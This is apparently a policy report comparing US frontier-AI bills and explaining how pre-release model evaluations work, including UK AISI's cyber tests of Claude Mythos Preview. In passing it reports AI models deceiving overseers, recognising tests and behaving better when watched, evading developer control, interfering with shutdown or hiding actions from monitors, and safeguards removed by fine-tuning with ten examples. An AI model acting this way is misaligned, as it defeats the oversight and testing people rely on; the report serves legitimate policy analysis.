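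This standard allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. In the one-in-1,000 case, a safeguard costing $50 million that halved the risk would prevent $650 million in expected harm. The model would pass without that safeguard, but a rule requiring every precaution worth its cost would make it mandatory. The people who bear the risk may also receive few of the benefits, and the bill does not specify how much weight assessors should give that.

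At the panel Keith covered, Schruers, of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and against what standard. He suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. The July text leaves much of this to regulations and to the assessors' own plans.

### Release without approval

Developers would not need an assessor's approval to release a model. Reports could be up to six months apart, so a model could be in public use for months before an assessor reported on it.

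One clause comes close to requiring a licence, because it says a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Under Secretary. But the statement covers only details such as the company's address, owners and contacts, and the Under Secretary has no power to reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $10,000 a day.

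An assessor that finds a model dangerous can report this but cannot stop the release. Only the Secretary of Commerce can do that, by issuing an emergency order.

### Stopping a model, day by day

If the FRONTIER Act were in force, an assessor that concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. The Secretary would then have no deadline and would not be required to act. The Secretary could also act without a referral.

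On 9 March the Secretary serves a provisional order suspending the model, effective immediately. Normally the developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger is too close to wait. Congressional committees must receive a copy of the order by 12 March. The bill requires publication of final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might not learn of this one.

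The developer has ten days, until 19 March, to ask for a hearing. If it asks on the last day, the Secretary has until 18 April to hold the hearing and decide. The developer can see the information behind the order, and the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary chooses the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order also judges the first challenge to it.

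The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 23 April, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. A developer that applied for a hearing immediately might shorten the order by several weeks. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. In this case officials would have five days after the latest possible hearing decision to complete a final order. If they missed the deadline, the developer could resume work on the model until the facts changed.

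A final order issued on 20 April would last 90 days, until 19 July. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at that time. The developer can ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

Until the final order is issued, the developer can go to court only to claim that the law itself violates the Constitution. For the 42 days from 9 March to 20 April, no judge could consider whether the Secretary had misread the evidence. Once the final order is issued, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, DC, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge can overturn the order if it is "arbitrary, capricious", an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying this test usually accept an agency's technical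 judgement if the agency has considered the evidence and explained its decision.

Violating an order could bring a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by releasing a slightly altered copy.

The power may cover more than imminent disasters. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". This arguably requires only the risk, not the harm, to be present or impending, so a model that presents a material risk today could meet the definition even if any disaster is years away. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning.

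In return for the new power, the government would give up some older ones. An emergency order would become the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, had called for legislation to address officials acting against developers without due process and under laws not designed for frontier AI. The clause would make it harder to repeat the informal pressure the administration put on Anthropic and OpenAI in June. It would not help a company if officials gave another reason for a restriction, as when the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute about military use.

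### When assessments would begin

The Under Secretary has 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. Very large developers must then hire an assessor within one year of the day the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client. If the new Congress passed the July text unchanged and it became law on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due by 28 August 2027. If the first such licence came on that day, developers would have until 28 August 2028 to hire assessors, almost 18 months after enactment. Reports are due at least every six months, so the first might not arrive until February 2029.

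The Under Secretary could shorten this wait by finishing the rules early, but must first publish a proposal and consider public comments. Delay is more likely, because the bill sets no deadline for issuing the first licence. If nobody qualified, or the Under Secretary chose not to license anyone, the duty to hire an assessor would never begin. Licensing one assessor would start the countdown to that duty for every very large developer, even if the assessor had room for only one client. The yearly compliance audits do not depend on licences and would become compulsory on 1 March 2028.

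### What states could still do

Section 9 of the July text would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, their protections for children and control over their own AI purchases. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and sue developers under the federal act, but their cases would have to pause if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

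The word "new" is ambiguous. It could mean duties that states create after the act passes, which would spare the laws in California, New York and Illinois, or it could mean any duty that the federal act does not already impose. The ban on enforcing as well as adopting laws suggests that the drafters had existing statutes in mind.

The restriction also has a wider scope than the federal duties. It protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model, including developers far below 10^26 operations, on whom the act would impose no safety duties. A state could not require these developers to have their precautions against catastrophe audited, and the federal government would not require it either. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warns that loose drafting might even lead courts to apply the clause to state laws that protect patients and consumers.

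ARI's main objection is that states would lose their powers immediately, while the market in private assessment would take years to develop. On the timetable above, California's incident reporting rules might be preempted on 1 March 2027, but the federal reporting system might not open until late August. No federal audit would be compulsory until March 2028. A clause delaying preemption until the federal duties took effect would solve most of this problem.

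On 19 November Trahan published a section-by-section summary in which the clause becomes floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. The revised bill followed in the week to 4 December. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico had reported that the revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

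A federal floor is easy to apply to some state laws. A 72-hour deadline would replace California's general 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and a future state law requiring an outside test before release would remain in force. The floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one respect and weaker in another, such as one with a 24-hour deadline but a narrower definition of an incident. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide whether such a law is more protective. Without a clear rule in the statute, courts would have to settle the question through lawsuits.

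Businesses that want one set of national rules would gain much less from a federal minimum that states could exceed than from full preemption. CCIA estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the value of preempting a few duties on frontier developers.

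### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals for federal legislation in June, and Anthropic followed with a draft bill in October. Anthropic's proposal would cover any developer above the compute threshold that met either its revenue test or its spending test. July's FRONTIER Act requires both, so Anthropic's proposal is broader and would cover the laboratory that had spent $12 billion without selling anything.

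Under Anthropic's October draft, the Commerce Department would need a judge's order to stop a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could act alone and face a judge weeks later. Requiring a judge's approval first would give developers some protection against political misuse of the power. Anthropic has particular reason to want that protection after its dispute with the Pentagon.

Requiring a judge's approval first need not cause much delay, because federal judges can already issue temporary restraining orders within hours in urgent cases, sometimes without hearing the other side. The greater difficulty is that a judge may lack the expertise to weigh contested technical evidence about a model in very little time. Congress could combine the two designs by letting the Secretary suspend a model immediately but requiring a judge's approval within a few days.

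### Supporters, critics and the charge of industry influence

The July bill has more support from public interest groups than the June draft had. Roll Call (2026) quoted ARI's president, Brad Carson, calling the draft's preemption of state laws a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules the most states could require rather than the least. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, Broadband Breakfast reports. The sponsors then narrowed preemption to catastrophic risk. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, now backs the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. ARI welcomed some of the changes but still objects to preemption without an expiry date.

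Supporters in Congress say the bill would regulate the largest developers without burdening smaller ones, and its high thresholds support that claim. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, also praised the bill's "clear, uniform" safety standards. The claim of uniformity is harder to defend now that Trahan would let stricter state laws stand.

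The accusation that developers are shaping their own regulation dates from the June draft. Public Citizen called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. Hendrix (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, did support it. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, told a conference in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside auditing.

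Parts of the July text would suit a large developer well. Such a company could choose its assessor, release a model without approval and ignore recommended corrections without a clear penalty, while states would lose the power to demand more. But developers would be unlikely to ask for fines of $10 million a day, prison terms or a minister's power to suspend a model without first going to a judge. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the bill, and critics of the industry had demanded the main change made between June and July. The public record shows that companies lobbied for federal rules and liked some of the bill's provisions, but not that they wrote it.

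## Testing by government before release

The FRONTIER Act would have private firms examine the largest developers' models under licences from the Commerce Department. Three other bills would give the job to government, one to the Energy Department, another to the National Security Agency (NSA), and the third to a department that does not yet exist. They differ most in what happens when a model does badly, which ranges from a written report to a ban on release.

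The idea of government testing before release predates the breaches of 2026. A Senate bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department lapsed when the previous U.S. Congress ended in January 2025.

### The Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) in September 2025. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme and would require developers of the largest models to take part (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025). The department runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, so it already has powerful computers and scientists with security clearances.

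The senators pressed for the same bill again after the 2026 breaches. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported on 15 September that they had written to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on it, and linked to the text of S. 2938. The senators argued in their letter that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November election, and Trump had dismissed talk of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. A legislative framework from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, includes an Energy Department programme with the same name.

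S. 2938 would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its developer earns or spends. A laboratory that had spent $12 billion without selling anything would escape most of the FRONTIER Act's duties, but it would have to take part in this programme. So would anyone who "substantially modifies" such a model for commercial use. A start-up that heavily retrained a large open-weight model could therefore have the same duties as the company that built it. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a joint resolution, which the president could veto. The threshold would therefore be slow to change as training becomes more efficient.

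A developer would have to give the department whatever it needed for its tests, which could include the model's code, weights and training data. These duties would begin when the developer took steps to start a training run, whether or not it planned to release the model. The department could therefore ask about an unreleased research model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face breach, if its training compute was above the threshold. OpenAI might reply that the bill covers only models "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" and that such a model was not, although American courts usually read that phrase broadly.

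The testers would estimate how likely a model was to cause an "adverse AI incident", such as a loss of control, a threat to critical infrastructure or an attempt to deceive its operators. They would have to attack the model's safeguards at least as skilfully as real attackers are likely to. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent outsiders. The developer would then receive a formal report on the risks the testers found.

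The bill forbids developers to release a model, even a harmless one, unless they have joined the programme and supplied the materials requested, but it sets no score that the model must reach. The department would recommend ways to contain the risks, but a developer that had cooperated fully could ignore them and release a model that had failed every test.

The bill also sets no deadline for the tests. A developer could argue that handing over the model counts as taking part, and release it while the testers were still working. The department could argue that taking part means waiting for the results, in which case a slow test might delay a model for months even if no one had found it dangerous. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence about timing.

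The bill is meant mainly to gather evidence, which helps explain these gaps. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have about nine months of testing to base the plan on. The department would also have to develop options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

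The fine for breaking the rules is at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so the minimum alone might not persuade it to delay a valuable release. The bill does not specify who would set a higher fine or what they should consider.

### The National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act would let officials insist on changes to a model. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. The Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Defense Department and the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect government networks. The NSA would examine the models.

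MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the agency access to each covered model before its first release, and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The review would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* describes "full" NSA access to the most powerful models, but gives no compute threshold.

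A developer that submitted a model on 1 March could expect a decision by 31 March, or by 30 April if the government used its single extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. Trump's order of 2 June also involves the NSA and a 30-day period, but developers can decline to take part and don't have to act on the testers' findings.

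If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. American merger law has a similar rule. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, and can then go ahead if officials have done nothing. Such a deadline prevents an agency from blocking a product by being slow. It would also allow the release of a dangerous AI model if the NSA had too few testers to finish in time, which is most likely when several developers submit models at once.

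American officials normally have to persuade a judge before they can stop a merger. Neither news report mentions a similar requirement in Gottheimer's bill, a way for developers to challenge a recommendation they think is mistaken, or a penalty for releasing a model without review.

A substantial modification would require another review. Without this rule, a developer could submit a weak version and strengthen it after approval. But a repair to a model's safeguards might also count as a substantial modification, and users would then have to wait up to 60 days for a safer version. The Commerce Department's regulations could prevent this delay by exempting urgent repairs.

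### A new department with power to refuse

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require companies to get government permission before developing an advanced model. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the bill on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, temporarily halt development of the most advanced models, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to set the rules for ending the halt.

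Under those rules, a company would submit a plan before developing a model and obtain final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor the model for dangerous capabilities in between. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could inspect powerful models before release and order companies to modify them, disconnect them from the internet or make them inoperable. A model would therefore stay off the market until officials approved it, which is the opposite of the default in the NSA bill.

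The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, describe what they would ban in two ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their short summary of the bill, applies the ban to AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". A court could reasonably decide that some existing models already do that. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both versions also include any AI capable of disempowering humanity, even if its other abilities are narrow.

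Hawley and Blumenthal define artificial superintelligence more strictly. A system must be able to work independently for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. It must meet all three conditions, while the Sanders and Casar release requires only one of two. The stricter definition matters less in practice because S. 2938 uses it only to decide what officials should study.

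Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect too late. The bill therefore also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a model's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Read literally, the ban would cover some existing models. Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI models, reported in December 2024 that several leading models sometimes deceived their overseers in experiments. The ban's reach would depend largely on how often and how well a model had to deceive people before the department treated it as having the banned characteristic.

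The press release sets no time limit on the halt, which would last until the department was running and had established its rules. When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, most of its agencies joined by March 2003, but those agencies already existed. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit most of its experts and then write rules on questions that researchers still dispute, so the halt could easily last more than a year. Developers would have a strong reason to help the department open quickly and to press it for lenient rules. The president would nominate the department's head, so a president who opposed the law could use the nomination to undermine it.

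People who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets, which Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty".

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group for stronger regulation, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". The Los Angeles Times considered the bill unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats will control the next Congress, but they have not united behind a ban, and Trump could veto it.

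### Cantwell's framework and the kill switch bill

Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that combines government testing with private auditing. MeriTalk reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write safety standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test the systems continuously, and independent auditors would verify before release that developers met the standards. The framework is not yet a bill, but it could become important because Cantwell may chair the committee again in January. S. 2938 went to the same committee.

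The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would require large operators to keep the technical ability to shut down their models, but would not require anyone to test a model before release. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order operators to use this ability. Such incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. They also include a model interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitoring system, even if nobody is harmed.

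An operator would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The operator could also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Defying the order could cost up to $20 million a day, and breaking the bill's other rules up to $2 million a day. Shutting down a company's own servers would not stop other people from running a model whose weights they had already downloaded.

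The government has already interrupted access to frontier models without such a law. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. Under the same controls, a developer that could verify nationality could have kept serving American customers, however dangerous the model was.

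### What a security agency can and cannot do well

Government has an advantage in tests that require classified knowledge. A tester who asks a model how to build a nuclear weapon has to know whether the answer is right, and much of the information needed to judge that is classified. Anthropic has worked with the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency since 2024 to examine what its models might reveal. A private assessor would need security clearances and secure premises to do the same work. The government's advantage is smaller in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in published research, and in hacking, where private companies also employ leading experts.

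Secrecy also keeps developers from training for the tests, but it prevents outside scientists from correcting them. If the NSA missed a danger because it used a poor test, nobody outside government could tell. The developer might not be allowed to see the evidence if the NSA exaggerated a danger, and engineers without clearances might be unable to read the recommendations they had to carry out.

Under S. 2938, each developer would receive a report and Congress would receive a plan with yearly updates, but the department would not have to publish any results. The kill switch bill would exempt companies' non-public submissions from freedom of information laws. None of the bills clearly guarantees that the public would learn which risks officials had tested for, how long the tests took or whether the developer had made the recommended changes, although officials could publish this information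 while protecting dangerous details.

The NSA would also have a conflict of interest that private assessors do not. It uses software flaws to spy on foreign targets, so a model that finds such flaws is valuable to the agency as well as dangerous. The agency kept one flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool that exploited it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in 2017, and the WannaCry attack then used it to disrupt British hospitals and many other organisations. An agency reviewing every frontier model would discover more such flaws and would have to choose between reporting and exploiting them. Copies of the models' weights held by the government would also be a target for thieves.

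Political independence would be a particular problem for the NSA because it is part of the Defense Department, which labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk during their dispute over military use. Under Gottheimer's bill, Anthropic would need the NSA's approval for its next frontier model. The NSA might judge the model fairly, but if its reasons were secret, Anthropic could find it hard to prove that a decision was unfair. Foreign customers might also distrust a model if an American spy agency had been given full access to it.

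A security agency is likely to concentrate on the dangers it knows best. The NSA review, as reported, would check whether models help with cyberattacks and certain weapons. It would not check for a model's tendency to evade its developer's control, which was central to the 2026 incidents. S. 2938 does cover loss of control and deception, as well as the erosion of civil liberties and healthy labour markets. One of its definitions of lost control, that a model "behaved contrary to its instruction", is so broad that it would include a chatbot that wrote 120 words when its operator asked for 100. The Energy Department would have to decide which failures mattered. It also could not learn from a classified test how a model would affect wages, since that depends on how employers use it.

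Congress could have security agencies run the tests that need classified knowledge, and a civilian agency run the rest and publish its methods. The Commerce Department's testing centre already brings NSA and Energy Department staff into its tests, so the arrangement would not be new. The centre's silence about its research in 2026 suggests that a law would have to require publication, not just permit it.

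### The schemes side by side

The table describes each bill as if it were law. It uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act for the licensed-assessor design. "Before release" means a test or review must come before a model reaches the public.

| Scheme | Who tests | Compulsory? | Before release? | Who can stop a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Yes | Unclear; the developer must join the programme first, but the bill sets no date for finishing tests | Nobody on the basis of a bad result; release is illegal without taking part | No stated maximum; minimum $1 million a day |
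| American AI Security Act | NSA | Yes | Yes, for 30 to 60 days | NSA, by recommending changes, unless the government misses its deadline | Not reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Yes | Yes, and permission also needed before development | The new department | 20 years in prison; loss of authorisation and assets |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | Shutdown capability only | No | Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident | $20 million a day |
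| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private assessors, for the very largest developers | Yes | No | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | $10 million a day; ten years in prison |
| US federal practice | Commerce Department centre, with NSA and other agencies | No | Often, by agreement | No tester; the Commerce Department has restricted access through export controls | None for refusing tests |
| California, New York and Illinois | Developers; Illinois adds outside compliance audits from 2028 | Outside tests are not | No | Nobody under these laws | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
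| European Union | Developers; outside evaluators under the Code; the AI Office if it chooses | Developers' tests are; outside tests only for signatories of the voluntary Code, with exceptions | No official review required | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United Kingdom | UK AISI | No | Often, by agreement | Nobody on the basis of its tests | None |
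| China | The company or an assessor it hires; officials also question models | Yes, for most public chatbots | Yes, mainly for content | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |

Of these schemes, only the NSA review, the Sanders and Casar bill, and China's filing system require developers to wait for an official decision before releasing a model. China's is the only one in force, and it mainly checks what a chatbot tells ordinary users. The European Commission can keep a model off the market, but developers do not have to wait for the Commission to review a model before releasing it.

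UK AISI and the Commerce Department's centre have the most experience of testing, having examined leading models for dangerous capabilities, but neither can forbid a release. The European Commission can restrict a model, but by early December it had not publicly evaluated one under its new powers. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have the power to refuse permission from the start, but no experience of testing.

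The penalties also differ widely. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine for failing to manage a systemic risk would be $600 million. Under the kill switch bill, the maximum fine for defying a shutdown order would reach that amount in 30 days. The minimum fine in S. 2938 would reach it in 600 days. California would have to prove 600 violations to fine the company that much.

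## What tests can establish, and who could carry them out

Every bill that requires outside examination relies on there being enough examiners who can determine how dangerous a model is. UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how much a careful evaluation can reveal and how soon its results go out of date.

### How an evaluation runs

An outside evaluation starts with the developer giving the testers a copy of the model or, more simply, an account through which they can send it instructions. Testers looking for dangerous abilities prefer versions with few or no guardrails, like those CAISI receives.

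The testers then choose a threat and define it more narrowly than "cyberattack", which is too vague to test. One threat UK AISI chose was an attacker who has already got into a company's network and wants to take control of all of it.

Testers then need tasks with results they can check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. But each exercise tests specific skills in isolation, while a real attack combines many. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a person would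 need 20 hours to complete them.

Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A language model only produces text, so they connect it to tools through a program, called a scaffold, that carries out its commands and returns the results. They also limit how much work the model may do, measured in tokens, the fragments of words that it reads and writes. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the network. Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so an attacker with more money could probably achieve more with it.

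Scoring can be as simple as checking whether the model retrieved the hidden text. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that evaluators must also read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning, or they may miss that it found an answer by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

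Finally, someone has to judge what the score means outside the test. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that sceptics doubt high scores lead to disasters, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch led to no catastrophe. Their argument is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast. It doesn't show that the ability is harmless, since a catastrophe also requires an attacker who wants one and can get past the safeguards.

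### What queries can show, and what internals add

Testers with query-only access can send a model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer does. This is enough to prove that a dangerous ability exists. If the model takes over a simulated network, for example, testers don't need to see its weights to know that it can. Query-only access is much less useful for proving that an ability is missing, because a refusal may mean that the model cannot do the task, that it has learned to decline, or that a separate filter blocked the answer.

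Testers who can retrain the model can start to separate these explanations, because they can train it until it stops refusing. This may take little training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues broke through the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They used a retraining service that OpenAI offered to customers, but a tester who had the model's weights could go further.

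Testers with access to the weights can also examine the numbers a model computes as it works, and they sometimes find information there that is missing from its answers. These methods are immature, and nobody can yet list a model's abilities by examining its weights.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need material from outside the model, such as its documentation, its training data and the developer's own test results. For some questions, such material matters more than the weights. For example, an examiner needs the logs to find out what a developer's agents have been doing inside the company.

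Deeper access also raises the risk of theft. Testers can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises or sending their tests to run on its computers, but the developer may then learn what they are testing for.

### What ten attempts can show, and 300

Mythos Preview took over the whole simulated network in 3 of its 10 attempts, which gives an estimated success rate of 30 per cent. Because the sample is so small, the standard exact 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 7 to 65 per cent. Three or more successes would occur less than 2.5 per cent of the time if the true rate were below 7 per cent, as would three or fewer if it were above 65 per cent.

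UK AISI later tested a newer version of the same model. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 6 successes in 10 attempts, which gives an interval of 26 to 88 per cent. This overlaps widely with the earlier version's interval. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37 per cent of the time.

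These 20 attempts therefore don't prove that the newer version was better. Stronger evidence comes from "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems. The earlier version could not complete it, but the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

A model's exact success rate may matter less to a regulator than the fact that it can succeed at all, because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 30 per cent, five independent attempts have an 83 per cent chance of producing at least one success. At 7 per cent, the chance is about 30 per cent. The attacker's odds might be worse on a real network, since a failed attempt could alert the defenders.

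Now suppose that testers try to make a model's safeguards fail and never manage it. Call the true failure rate *p*. The probability of *n* clean results in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of the left side is close to −*np*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, a failure rate of 1 per cent is still possible. At that rate, if attackers made 100,000 such requests a day, 1,000 would succeed. Testers would need about 3 million clean runs to lower the bound to one in a million.

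The incidents of 2026 show how easily a small sample can miss rare events. Anthropic searched its records and found intrusions in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random check of 300 of those runs would have had a 1.3 per cent chance of finding any of the intrusions.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 runs consist of 30 questions asked ten times each, and the model always treats a given question the same way, the testers effectively have 30 trials and the bound is about 10 per cent. Real use also includes attackers, who search for requests that work and share them rather than choosing requests at random.

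### Why a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one

A test can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but a failure doesn't prove that it is unable to, because the testers may not have found the right tools, instructions or budget. When the earlier version of Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute noted that it had got stuck in the ordinary office computing sections. The failure therefore provided little evidence about the model's skill with industrial controls. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may behave better then than in normal use.

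A good result also applies only to the version the testers examined. Mythos Preview, for example, kept its name while its scores rose. Developers retrain models after release, users connect them to new tools, and anyone who holds the weights can train them further.

The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report when a developer makes a "substantial modification", but the US House text defines this as a significant change in how the developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights. If a developer retrained a model and offered it to the same customers in the same way, it could argue that this did not count, even if the new version had stronger hacking skills. Officials could reply that such a version was a new model. They could settle the question in the detailed criteria, which the bill gives them 180 days to write.

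A test before release also comes too late if the model causes harm while the developer uses it internally, as in the Hugging Face breach. Testing can cause harm too, since some of the year's intrusions began in test environments left connected to the internet.

A clean result is still useful, because if skilled testers with a large budget and a model without safeguards cannot get help with a weapon, an amateur probably can't either. The result is more reassuring the harder the testers tried, so a report that gives only the score leaves out the information readers need most.

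### When the tests become too easy

Evaluators often describe a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. UK AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, which makes 16 minutes its 80 per cent time horizon. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the leading models' horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than the new trend predicted.

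The test was also almost too easy for both models. The set has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once the testers removed the limit. The AI Security Institute keeps the limit so that it can compare new models with old ones, although this understates what the new ones can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

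METR has the same difficulty with software tasks. In May 2026 it estimated Mythos Preview's 50 per cent time horizon at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The result is therefore only a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

Harder tests take time and money to build, because someone has to design a task that lasts several days and, ideally, pay experts to attempt it for comparison. UK AISI has timed people on a little over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. It is also developing simulated networks with active defenders.

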